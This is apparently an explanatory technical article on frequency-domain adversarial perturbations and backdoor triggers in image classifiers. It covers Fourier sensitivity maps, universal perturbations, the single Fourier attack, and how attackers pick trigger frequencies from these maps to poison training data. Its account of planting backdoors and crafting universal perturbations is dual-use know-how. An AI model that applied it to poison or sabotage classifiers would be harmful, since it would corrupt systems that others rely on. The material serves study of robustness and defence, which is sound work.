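# Frequency-domain adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers in image classifiers

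## Background: images as sums of sinusoids, adversarial perturbations and backdoors

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Changes to the picture that a person would hardly notice can alter the class it assigns. Most research describes these changes pixel by pixel, but frequency-domain research describes them as waves. Researchers add one faint sinusoidal pattern at a time to a set of test images and record how often the classifier errs at each frequency the pixel grid can hold. The results form a sensitivity map, which many papers call a Fourier heat map, with one cell for each frequency. Researchers have used these maps to compare training methods, to find single patterns that fool a classifier on many images, and to choose the patterns that trigger backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains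 into a model.

### The Fourier transform of an image

A grey image of N×N pixels is a table of N² brightness values. The same image is also a weighted sum of sinusoids, and the Fourier transform finds the weights. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the discrete version as a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix, so no information disappears on the way. If f(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n, the transform and its inverse are

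$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} f(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

$$f(m,n)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1} F(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

The pair (u,v) is the frequency, the number of cycles the wave completes down and across the image. A wave with frequency (1,0) completes one cycle from top to bottom, and one with frequency (3,4) forms diagonal stripes. F(u,v) is a complex number whose modulus gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase, which determines where the crests fall. Shifting a wave changes only its phase. For colour images, researchers usually transform each of the three channels separately.

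Pixels are real numbers and the individual terms of the inverse formula are not, so the terms have to combine in a way that cancels the imaginary parts. They do so in pairs. The coefficient at (N−u, N−v) must be the complex conjugate of the one at (u,v), and the two terms together then make an ordinary cosine:

$$\frac{2|F(u,v)|}{N^2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(um+vn)}{N}+\varphi\right)$$

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, state that an image is real if and only if its coefficients pair up in this way. A 32×32 grid has 1,024 coefficients. Four are their own partners and the other 1,020 form 510 pairs, which leaves 514 distinct waves. A full map with 1,024 cells therefore shows 510 of these waves twice, mirrored through its centre. Mirrored cells have the same frequency, so any difference between them comes from the phase of the wave or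 the choice of test images.

The constant term F(0,0) is the sum of all the pixels, so it is proportional to the average brightness. When N is even, the highest frequency is at (N/2, N/2), a one-pixel checkerboard that changes sign with every horizontal or vertical step. Past N/2 the frequency falls again. On a 32-pixel grid, for example, (31,0) is the partner of (1,0) and has the same frequency. The raw array therefore has the low frequencies in its four corners and the checkerboard in the middle.

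Most authors rearrange the array before they draw it. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, always move the low frequencies to the centre, and so do Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*. Tsuzuku and Sato put the high frequencies there. A bright blob in the middle of a map therefore marks low frequencies under the first convention and high frequencies under the second, and readers can't tell from the picture alone which convention was used. Cropping can also mislead them. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection with a thousand classes, Yin and colleagues draw only the 63×63 square around the lowest frequency, so the map stops at 31 cycles, while the usual 224-pixel input can hold 112.

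An attacker changes pixels, but it is useful to describe those changes as waves, partly because of how convolutional networks process images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its input. If the image wraps around at its edges, this operation multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a number and never mixes frequencies. Real networks put nonlinear steps between these layers, so the frequencies stay separate only approximately, but this separation still makes a single wave a natural thing to test.

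### Where natural images keep their power

The power spectrum of an image gives the squared amplitude of its waves at each frequency. A teaching page, *Fourier transform*, illustrates frequency with a photograph of a squirrel. The plain grey background is low-frequency because it changes slowly from pixel to pixel, while the hairs of the tail are high-frequency because they alternate rapidly with what lies behind them. Low frequencies dominate in most photographs. Yin and colleagues averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the validation images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, and found them concentrated at low frequencies.

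According to *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*, amplitude in natural images drops roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, although the exact slope varies from image to image. Power therefore drops roughly as 1/f². In a 32×32 image that followed this rule exactly, the 48 coefficients with at most four cycles per image width would make up under 5% of the coefficients but hold a little over half of all the variation around the average brightness. The same paper describes the spectra of the medical images it studies as highly unnatural, so a reader with a radiology classifier should measure the spectrum instead of assuming it follows this rule.

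This matters when reading a map because experimenters usually give every wave the same size. A low-frequency wave of that size is added to a lot of existing variation, while a high-frequency one may be far larger than anything the image already contains at that frequency. For this reason, Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" as relative terms. Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies, but it counts as high-frequency compared with a photograph.

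### How large a perturbation is

The two common norms are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. Suppose an attacker changes four pixels by 3, −4, 0 and 0. The L2 norm is √(9+16) = 5 and the L-infinity norm is 4. Changing all four by 2.5 gives the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm of 2.5. An L2 limit therefore lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, whereas under an L-infinity limit the attacker can make a larger total change by spreading it over many.

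A sinusoid is spread across the whole image. On a 32×32 grey image, a checkerboard with L2 norm 1 changes every pixel by 1/32, and a cosine wave with the same norm changes no pixel by more than √2/32. The L2 norm is the same, up to a constant factor, whether computed over pixels or over frequencies, because the Fourier transform is an orthogonal change of basis up to that factor.

Comparing perturbation norms across papers requires checking both the pixel scale and the image size. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) use pixel values from 0 to 255 and allow an L2 norm of 2,000 or an L-infinity norm of 10. The average image norms are about 50,000 and 250, so either limit is about 4% of the image norm. On the 0-to-1 scale that Yin and colleagues use, the limits become about 7.8 and 10/255, and the second is the figure Tsuzuku and Sato report.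 Image size matters because an L2 norm of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, spread evenly, shifts each value in a 32×32 colour image by about 4.6 steps out of 255, but each value in a 224×224 colour image by about two-thirds of a step.

Papers on backdoors often give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) instead. It is 10·log₁₀(M²/E) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the mean squared change, so a higher figure means that the altered image is closer to the original. PSNR is the L2 norm corrected for image size and put on a logarithmic scale. Hammoud and Ghanem list 27.03 dB for a visible stamp in the corner of ImageNet pictures and 47.26 dB for one of their own frequency triggers. These figures correspond to typical changes of about 11 steps and 1 step out of 255. Since PSNR depends only on the mean squared change, a slow wave and a checkerboard of equal norm have the same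 PSNR, however different they look. Hammoud and Ghanem also report two measures of structural and perceptual similarity.

### Perturbing one image, perturbing all images, and planting a backdoor

The classic adversarial perturbation is computed for a single image. The attacker takes a trained model and searches for a small change that makes the model assign the image to another class. With full knowledge of the network (a white-box attack), the attacker follows the gradient of the model's loss. With only query access (a black-box attack), the attacker submits altered images and observes the model's outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In both cases, the attacker must be able to alter the input and must repeat the search for each new image.

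A universal adversarial perturbation removes that last burden. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as one fixed pattern v that stays within a size limit ξ and changes the model's answer on most images:

$$\|v\|_p\le\xi,\qquad P\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here k̂(x) is the class that the model assigns to image x, p selects the norm, and δ is the largest share of images whose predicted class may stay the same. They built such patterns from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others. On the VGG-F network, the pattern changed 93.7% of the predictions. Their method needs white-box access to some network, but not always to the target. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the predictions of each of five other architectures. Tsuzuku and Sato's search over sinusoids needs only the predicted labels. Neither attack changes the trained model.

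Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor exploits a weakness that the attacker has created. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen class. The trained model then behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data, because the attacker must add the trigger to both the training images and the images to be misclassified.

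Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish attackers with full control of training, who train the network themselves, from those with partial control, who can only slip images into a data set that somebody else collects and trains on. Hammoud and Ghanem assume full control. Their victim gives an outside trainer the data and the choice of architecture, then accepts the trained network if its validation accuracy is satisfactory. The attacker can train as many trial networks as the budget allows, and so can easily compute a sensitivity map. An attacker who only posts poisoned images online would have to compute the map on a substitute network and hope that it resembles the victim's.

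An attacker with partial control often cannot use wrong labels either, because an inspector would notice a frog labeled "truck". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. According to NIST, such attacks are more realistic but typically need more poisoned images.

### What the reported percentages count

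The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not either prediction was right. It needs to be compared with a baseline because random noise also changes some predictions. When Tsuzuku and Sato added random noise with an L-infinity limit of 10/255 to ImageNet pictures, between 8% and 12% of the predictions changed, depending on the network.

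For backdoors, the poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Guo and colleagues also define the rate within a class, which is more informative for clean-label attacks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% rate means 500 poisoned images, which make up a tenth of the target class if they all belong to it.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the count. Otherwise, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten equally large classes. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on images without the trigger, and it is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained on untouched data. Guo and colleagues report that the first published backdoor of this type achieved an ASR above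 99% on the handwritten digits of MNIST with a poisoning rate of 10%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.17%.

Fooling rate and ASR are easy to confuse when the trigger is a disruptive pattern. A wave that scatters predictions over all the classes has a high fooling rate but would make a poor trigger. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations drove most images into a few dominant classes. Part of a high ASR could therefore come from the wave's effect on any model, poisoned or clean. Measuring the same trigger's ASR on a clean model would test this.

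### From a map to a trigger

The idea that a pattern that already fools a clean model should also make a good trigger predates its frequency-domain version. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and others that used a universal perturbation as the trigger and reached an ASR of around 90% on traffic signs with poisoning rates between 1.7% and 4.7%. Plain stamps and blended pictures also work as triggers, so this result does not establish that the attack worked because the pattern was already adversarial.

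Hammoud and Ghanem's procedure contains the same step. They train a clean network, map its sensitivity to each frequency, place the trigger at the most sensitive frequencies, and then train another network on the poisoned data. The map records how the clean network fails on waves it was never trained to interpret, whereas the new network has to learn the trigger as a sign of one class. There is reason to expect sensitive frequencies to make good triggers, because a frequency that disturbs a network is one that its layers pass on, so a signal there should be easy to learn. But a network may also be sensitive at a frequency because natural images carry useful information there. A trigger would then have to compete with that information, which it would not have to do at a frequency that is almost empty in natural images.

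Training can also change the sensitivity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs (passes through the training data), adding universal perturbations to about half of the images without changing the labels. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A poisoner likewise trains a network on images that carry a fixed pattern, but ties the pattern to one class. Determining whether the clean network's map helps predict the result requires experiments that compare triggers of equal size at equal poisoning rates, some at frequencies chosen from the map and some at other frequencies.

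## How to measure a classifier's sensitivity frequency by frequency

Many published sensitivity maps follow the method of Yin and colleagues. For example, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses it unchanged to compare networks across several datasets. But researchers differ in what they record, how large a wave they add and how they treat colour, and these choices alone can produce different maps of the same network.

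### Building and adding the waves

Making a map requires a Fourier basis matrix U(i,j) for each frequency. This is a real-valued pattern the size of the image, with L2 norm 1, whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at (i,j) and its mirror cell. On an N×N grid it is a cosine:

$$U_{i,j}(m,n)=c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(im+jn)}{N}+\varphi\right)$$

The constant c, which makes the norm equal to 1, is √2/N for most frequencies. For the four frequencies that are their own mirror partners, c is 1/N at phase φ = 0, because the cosine there takes only the values 1 and −1. The researcher then uses the waves as follows.

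1. Run the classifier on the unaltered test images and keep its predictions and losses as a baseline.
2. Build U(i,j) for one frequency.
3. For each image X, pick a sign r at random, +1 or −1, and compute X + r·v·U(i,j), where v is the chosen norm. In a colour image, add the wave to every channel.
4. Run the classifier on the altered images.
5. Average the result over the images and enter it in cell (i,j) and in its mirror cell.
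6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other frequency, with the same images and the same v.

What the map measures depends on whether each image gets its own random sign. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate sign for each image in its formula. (It maps compression software instead of classifiers, so it records the PSNR of the reconstructed picture.) The documentation of the code that Yin and colleagues released, *Generate Fourier heat maps of image classification models*, lists random sign flips as an option that users can turn off, so two people running the same code can produce different kinds of map.

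Yin and colleagues' definition also does not specify the phase φ. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's public function for generating the waves, `rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases`, uses phase zero unless the user specifies a shift. It produces each distinct wave only once, so users don't need to test the mirrored half of the map.

### How large the wave is in pixels

The norm v is easier to judge when converted to pixel values. A wave of norm v in one channel changes a pixel by at most v·√2/N on the 0-to-1 scale. Yin and colleagues use a norm of 4 on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, so the peak change is 4 × 1.414/32 = 0.177, or about 45 steps out of 255. At the same norm, the checkerboard changes every pixel by about 32 steps. On 224×224 ImageNet images they use a norm of 15.7, and the peak change is about 25 steps. The ImageNet waves have almost four times the norm of the CIFAR-10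 waves but a little over half the peak change.

These figures assume that v applies to each colour channel separately. Yin and colleagues write that they perturb every channel independently, and the documentation describes each basis wave as an array with a height and a width but no channel dimension. Both descriptions fit this assumption but don't confirm it, because the documentation defines the norm setting only as the L2 norm of the perturbations. If v = 4 covered all three channels together, the CIFAR-10 peak would drop from 45 steps to 26. Anyone using the code can check by turning clipping off, subtracting the original image from the altered one, and computing the norm of the difference for one channel and for all three. If v applies per channel, the norms will be 4 for one channel and 6.9 for all three. If it covers all three together, they will be 2.3 and 4.

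"Independently" could also mean that each channel gets its own random sign. Then only a quarter of the altered images have grey stripes, with red, green and blue rising and falling together. The other three-quarters have coloured stripes, because one channel falls where the other two rise. A network might tolerate grey stripes but fail on coloured ones, so a paper that reports a sensitivity map should state how the signs were chosen.

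### Counting changed predictions

The simplest quantity to record is the error rate, the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Yin and colleagues plot it in their main maps. It includes the mistakes the classifier makes without any wave, and this baseline can be large. For the ordinarily trained networks of Huang and colleagues, it is 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs. On a shared scale, a cell showing 45% would have the same colour for both datasets, but it would mean a rise of 39 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 6 on Tiny ImageNet. The released code returns the baseline along with the map, so subtracting it takes one line of code.

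Tsuzuku and Sato use the fooling rate, the share of predictions that a wave changes, which can be measured without correct labels. It is never smaller than the change in the error rate, and it can be larger because a wave sometimes corrects mistakes as well as causing them. Suppose a classifier is right on six images out of ten, and a wave spoils two of the right predictions and corrects two of the wrong ones. The error rate stays at 40%, so its change is zero, while the fooling rate is 40% because four of the ten predictions changed.

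Neither rate changes when a perturbation alters the network's output but not the predicted class, so Yin and colleagues also measure how far a layer's output moves. For a layer h with output z_h, each cell of the map holds the average of ‖z_h(X) − z_h(X + r·v·U(i,j))‖ over the images. They compute this at the initial convolution, after each of three blocks of layers, and at the class scores. Comparing these maps can show the depth at which a network starts to damp a frequency. But the code can rescale each layer's map so that its largest value is 1, which hides how strongly the layer responds overall.

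### Recording the change in loss

Attackers who want to choose trigger frequencies often prefer the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It registers a loss of confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, define sensitivity as the mean rise in this loss, for a backdoor attack on Vision Mamba, a type of network that reads an image as a sequence of patches:

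$$S(u,v)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal V}\Big[\ell\big(f(I+\epsilon P_{u,v}),y\big)-\ell\big(f(I),y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, u and v are the two coordinates of the frequency, so v no longer stands for the norm. 𝒱 is a set of clean validation images, f is the network, y is the correct class and ℓ is the loss. P is the sinusoid and ε sets its size. Wu and Zhang correctly subtract the baseline, but they don't give the value of ε, the phase or the number of images, so another researcher would have to guess all three to reproduce the map. Their formula also has no random sign, so every image receives the same wave.

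To see what difference the sign makes, write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of one image, and H for the matrix of second derivatives. Returning to v for the norm, a small wave changes the loss by approximately

$$\ell(X+rvU)-\ell(X)\;\approx\; r\,v\,(g\cdot U)+\tfrac12 v^2\,U^{\top}HU$$

The gradient term changes sign with r, whereas the curvature term does not. Suppose the gradient term is 0.2 and the curvature term is 0.1 for some image. Adding the wave raises the loss by 0.3, and subtracting it lowers the loss by 0.1. Over many random signs the average is 0.1, which is the curvature term alone. With a fixed sign, the average over images keeps the gradient term too:

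$$\text{random signs: }\ \tfrac12 v^2\,\overline{U^{\top}HU}\qquad\qquad \text{fixed sign: }\ v\,(\bar g\cdot U)+\tfrac12 v^2\,\overline{U^{\top}HU}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the images. The cancellation under random signs is only statistical. With n images, a remainder of typical size v·s/√n survives, where s is the root-mean-square value of g·U. Testing each image with both signs removes it exactly, at twice the cost.

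If a network uses rectified linear units, as many do, its class scores are linear functions of the pixels within small regions, so the curvature comes only from the cross-entropy formula. Differentiating that formula twice shows that the curvature, UᵀHU, is the variance, weighted by the predicted class probabilities, of the rates at which the wave raises the different class scores. It is zero for a wave that raises all the scores equally, and nearly zero for an image that the network classifies with near-certainty. Because a variance cannot be negative, a clearly negative cell is a sign of sampling noise when the waves are small and their signs are random. A fixed-sign map can have truly negative cells at frequencies where the wave helps the classifier.

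A fixed sign is useful for designing a trigger because an attacker adds the same trigger, with the same sign and phase, to every image. However, if a wave raises the loss on half of the images and lowers it by a similar amount on the other half, the average gradient term is close to zero even though the loss changed on every image. At the norms that Yin and colleagues use, the waves are too large for the two-term approximation to be accurate, but random signs still remove every odd power of v, which a fixed sign keeps.

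Mean loss and error rate can also rank frequencies in opposite orders. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten images. Wave A lowers this probability to 0.45 on six images and doesn't change the other four. The classifier gets the six images wrong, and its loss on each rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. Wave B lowers the probability to 0.001 on two images and doesn't change the other eight. It causes only two errors, but the loss on each rises by ln 900, or about 6.8, so the mean loss over the ten images rises by 1.36, compared with 0.42 for wave A.

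| | Images now wrong | Error rate | Mean rise in loss | Median rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave A | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Wave B | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1.36 | 0 |

A is three times as harmful as B by error rate, but B is more than three times as harmful as A by mean loss. The second result is due entirely to two images on which the classifier is confidently wrong. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few such images can determine the colour of a cell. Publishing the median beside the mean would show when this happens.

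### Transforming the gradient instead of adding waves

The gradient term g·U is the rate at which the loss rises as a wave's amplitude increases from zero. A researcher with full access to the network can compute this rate for every frequency at once without adding any waves. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) does this by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient.

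A two-pixel image shows why this works. Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of brightness in the left pixel and by 1 in the right, so the gradient is g = (3, 1). The two waves that fit on this grid are the constant pattern (1, 1)/√2 and the alternating pattern (1, −1)/√2. Adding a small amount t of the alternating pattern raises the left pixel by t/√2 and lowers the right by the same amount, so the loss rises by (3 − 1)t/√2 = 1.41t. Adding the same amount of the constant pattern raises the loss by (3 + 1)t/√2 = 2.83t. Applying the two-pixel Fourier transform to (3, 1) gives the same two numbers, 2.83 and 1.41.

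Krishnamachari and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose x is the image in pixels, x_a is the same image in other coordinates, and an invertible linear map A takes x_a to x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x_a is A*g, where A* is the adjoint of A (its conjugate transpose). This equals A⁻¹g exactly when A is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths. The inverse Fourier transform is unitary if one puts a factor of 1/N on both the forward and the inverse formula. Then

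$$\nabla_{\mathcal F x}\,\ell=\mathcal F(\nabla_x \ell)$$

The gradient with respect to an image's Fourier coefficients is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to its pixels. The same proof applies to other length-preserving changes of basis, such as the discrete cosine transform.

To measure this, they compute the loss for each labelled image, backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to the pixels, average the gradient over the colour channels and take the Fourier transform. They then square the magnitude of each coefficient and sum the squares in rings around zero frequency, rounding each coefficient's distance from zero to the nearest whole number to choose its ring. They divide each ring's sum by the total, excluding the zero-frequency term, to get its share of the gradient's power, and average these shares over 1,000 validation images. The squared magnitude combines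 the responses to the sine and cosine at each frequency, so the measure covers every phase. Squaring also prevents gradients from different images from cancelling in the average.

The result is a profile of shares, so a network that is twice as sensitive as another at every frequency has the same profile, and the measure cannot show which of the two is more robust. Each image also counts equally, even if the network is so sure of it that the gradient is tiny. The rings also contain different numbers of coefficients. On a 32×32 grid, the ring at distance 1 contains 8 and the ring at distance 15 contains 84, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would have a profile more than ten times as high at distance 15 as at distance 1. A profile that rises towards high frequencies is evidence that the network is more sensitive to high frequencies only if it rises faster than the number of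 coefficients.

Averaging the gradient over the colour channels measures sensitivity only to grey waves. If a network responds equally strongly to red and green stripes but with opposite signs, the two gradients cancel in the average and the network appears insensitive to that frequency. Transforming each channel separately and adding the powers would avoid this.

The gradient describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of a wave of norm 4. Krishnamachari and colleagues compared their gradient profiles with maps of the error rate at that norm. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, both methods showed sensitivity to the same broad range of frequencies. They compared only broad ranges, and did so by eye, so the result does not establish that the two methods would agree on individual frequencies.

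### What each measure costs

A 32×32 grid has 514 distinct waves. Yin and colleagues use 1,000 images for their CIFAR-10 error map, and a map from that many images takes 514,000 forward passes. The gradient method needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes for the same images.

| Measure | Used by | Needs correct labels | Passes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Yin and colleagues | Yes | 514,000 forward |
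| Fooling rate | Tsuzuku and Sato | No | 515,000 forward, including the clean images |
| Mean rise in loss | Wu and Zhang | Yes | 515,000 forward, including the clean images |
| Share of gradient power | Krishnamachari and colleagues | Yes | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward |

Computing time rises quickly with image size. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues average over all 50,000 validation images. Their cropped 63×63 map has 3,969 cells, made up of one constant term and 1,984 mirrored pairs, which gives 1,985 distinct waves. Testing every wave on every image takes about 99 million forward passes, which would take almost 14 hours on a graphics processor that classifies 2,000 images a second. The full 224×224 grid has 25,090 distinct waves, so the same processor would need about a week for all 50,000 images, or three and a half hours for 1,000.

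In Wu and Zhang's procedure, the attacker recomputes the map for the current network in each round of training. The gradient method would take much less computation, and their attacker has the access it requires. Someone with only query access has to measure sensitivity by adding the waves.

### How a map goes wrong, and how to tell

If the norm is too large, nearly every wave causes misclassification and the map shows little difference between frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet maps at norm 40, for example, where the waves peak at about 64 steps out of 255, the error rate is at least 95% over a large area around the centre. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of ImageNet, so a broad plateau near those error rates indicates only that the waves were too strong. Halving the norm usually makes the differences visible again.

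The norm also affects comparisons between networks well before that point. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to depend mainly on low frequencies and another to spread its sensitivity across all frequencies. Averaged over all waves, the second network was 8.4 percentage points more accurate at norm 3 (60.8% against 52.4%), but only 1.2 points more accurate at norm 4. Mapping sensitivity at two or three norms therefore gives much more reliable evidence than mapping it at one.

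Clipping is harder to notice. An altered image can have pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the released code lets the user clip these to the valid range. On a white background, clipping removes the bright half of the wave and keeps the dark half. A CIFAR-10 wave with a peak of 45 steps then has only half its amplitude at the intended frequency, and it darkens the area by about 14 steps on average. The result for a high-frequency cell may therefore be partly due to lower brightness. If clipping has distorted the wave, the Fourier transform of the difference between the clipped and original images will have more than two non-zero cells. Running the test without clipping avoids the distortion but gives the classifier images that no camera or file could supply, so it makes sense to report results with and without clipping.

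A related mistake is to add the wave after the pipeline has standardised its inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a wave of norm 4 added at this stage is equivalent to a wave of norm 1 on the original pixel scale, so the map makes the classifier look less sensitive than it is at every frequency.

Random signs test only two opposite phases of each wave, because flipping the sign shifts the wave by exactly half a cycle. At eight cycles per 32 pixels, a cosine at phase zero takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 from row to row. Shifted by an eighth of a cycle, it becomes 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71. The L2 norm is the same, but the peak falls from 45 steps to 32, and a network that samples every second row receives quite different inputs. The remedy is to repeat the map with a quarter-cycle shift and compare the two maps. This brings the number of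 waves on a 32×32 grid to 1,024, since the four self-paired waves become zero at every pixel when shifted by a quarter cycle and so add no second version.

With too few images, a map looks speckled, and its extreme cells are the least trustworthy. At a true error rate of 50%, the standard error of a cell is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100. Suppose the true rate is 50% at all 514 frequencies and a researcher measures each on its own 100 images. The highest cell will be near 65% by chance alone, and an attacker who picks that frequency will gain nothing, because it is no more sensitive than the others. Using the same images for every frequency helps, because a difficult image then affects all the cells. A researcher can also compute two maps from separate halves of the images. If the top frequencies in one half aren't near the top in the other, the ranking is not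 reliable. A researcher choosing a frequency should select it on one half and report its effect on the other.

A cropped map with unlabelled axes can look like a full one. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map covers only about 8% of the full grid's cells. Even a slight crop matters on small images. A 31×31 map of a 32×32 grid omits only one row and one column, but these contain every wave with 16 cycles down or across the image, including the checkerboard.

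## How to test a single sinusoid as an adversarial perturbation

A sensitivity map can be used to find universal adversarial perturbations, since the cell with the highest value corresponds to a single wave that disturbs the classifier on many images. Tsuzuku and Sato turned this into an attack, which they had a theoretical reason to expect would work, based on how convolutional layers act on waves.

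### Why a linear convolution is most sensitive to a single wave

A convolutional layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours and uses the same weights h(k) everywhere. Take one row of N pixels and one channel, and let the padding wrap around, so that the left neighbour of the first pixel is the last pixel. If the input is a wave of frequency u, the output at pixel m is

$$\sum_k h(k)\,e^{2\pi i u(m-k)/N}=\Big(\sum_k h(k)\,e^{-2\pi i uk/N}\Big)\,e^{2\pi i um/N}$$

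The sum in brackets is the same at every pixel, so the layer multiplies the wave by one number without changing its frequency. The layer's matrix is therefore diagonal in the Fourier basis. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) gives the two-dimensional version for a single filter, whose singular values (the factors by which it stretches different inputs) are the magnitudes of the kernel's Fourier transform.

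For example, applying the kernel [1, −2, 1] to a row of 32 pixels replaces each pixel with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice its own value. This multiplies a wave of frequency u by 2cos(2πu/32) − 2.

| Cycles in 32 pixels | Pixel values | Multiplier | Response after one layer | Response after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1, 0, −1, 0, … | −2 | 2 | 4 |
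| 16 | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | −4 | 4 | 16 |

After one layer, the fastest wave, with 16 cycles, is twice as strong as the wave with 8 cycles. After two layers it is four times as strong, and after ten such layers it would be 1,024 times as strong. Mixing waves doesn't help an attacker. An input with L2 norm 1 whose energy is split equally between 8 and 16 cycles has a norm of √((4² + 16²)/2), or about 11.7, after the second layer, whereas the fastest wave alone reaches 16.

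Tsuzuku and Sato prove that, for any stack of linear convolutional layers that preserve image size, the input of a given L2 norm that most disturbs the output is a wave of a single frequency. In a colour image, this wave may need a different amplitude and phase in each channel. A kernel with real weights scales a complex wave and its complex conjugate by factors of equal magnitude, so the attacker can add the two to get a real-valued sinusoid.

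Skip connections and batch normalisation don't affect this conclusion. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which adds 1 to each multiplier. In the example, 0, −2 and −4 become 1, −1 and −3, so the constant pattern gets through, but the waves stay separate. Batch normalisation in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed number and shifts it by another. The shift cancels when one image's output is subtracted from another's, and the multiplication is equivalent to rescaling the kernel's weights.

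Strides weaken the result because they merge different frequencies. A layer with stride 2 keeps every second output pixel, so the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 1 and is indistinguishable from a constant. In two dimensions, a stride of s merges the frequencies in groups of s², and the most disturbing input is a combination of waves from one group. For a single layer with stride 2, each group has only four waves, but strides multiply along the network. The usual ImageNet versions of ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and DenseNet reduce a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid, a total stride of 32. Even if every step were linear, the theorem would only place the most disturbing input in one of 49 groups of 1,024 frequencies each.

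### What the theory leaves unproved

Real networks put rectified linear units between the convolutions, and these set negative values to zero. Which values are negative depends on the image, so the network no longer applies the same filter at every position, and a wave of one frequency comes out as a mix of frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail in deep networks. Based on the theory, they expect waves to disturb the hidden layers, and they test whether this happens.

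The theorem also concerns the size of the disturbance and does not guarantee that the predicted class changes. ResNets average each channel over the whole image just before they compute the class scores, and a wave averages to zero. In a purely linear network of this kind without strides, no sinusoid except the constant pattern would affect the scores. A rectifier changes this because it sets the negative half of a cosine to zero, which raises the average to 1/π, or about 0.32, of the amplitude. A full explanation of why waves change predictions therefore needs the nonlinear part of the network, which the theory leaves out.

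Padding matters less, because for a small kernel on a large image, the outputs of zero-padded and wrap-around convolution differ only near the edges. Most networks pad their images with zeros, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the exact Fourier decomposition then no longer holds. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats wrap-around convolution as an approximation to ordinary convolution.

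### The single Fourier attack

The attacker chooses only two whole numbers, the vertical and horizontal frequency of the wave, whereas a universal perturbation built pixel by pixel for a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 adjustable values. Tsuzuku and Sato find the frequency by mapping fooling rates. They scale each wave to the chosen L-infinity limit, add it to every colour channel, clip the result to the valid pixel range, and keep the wave that changes the most predicted labels.

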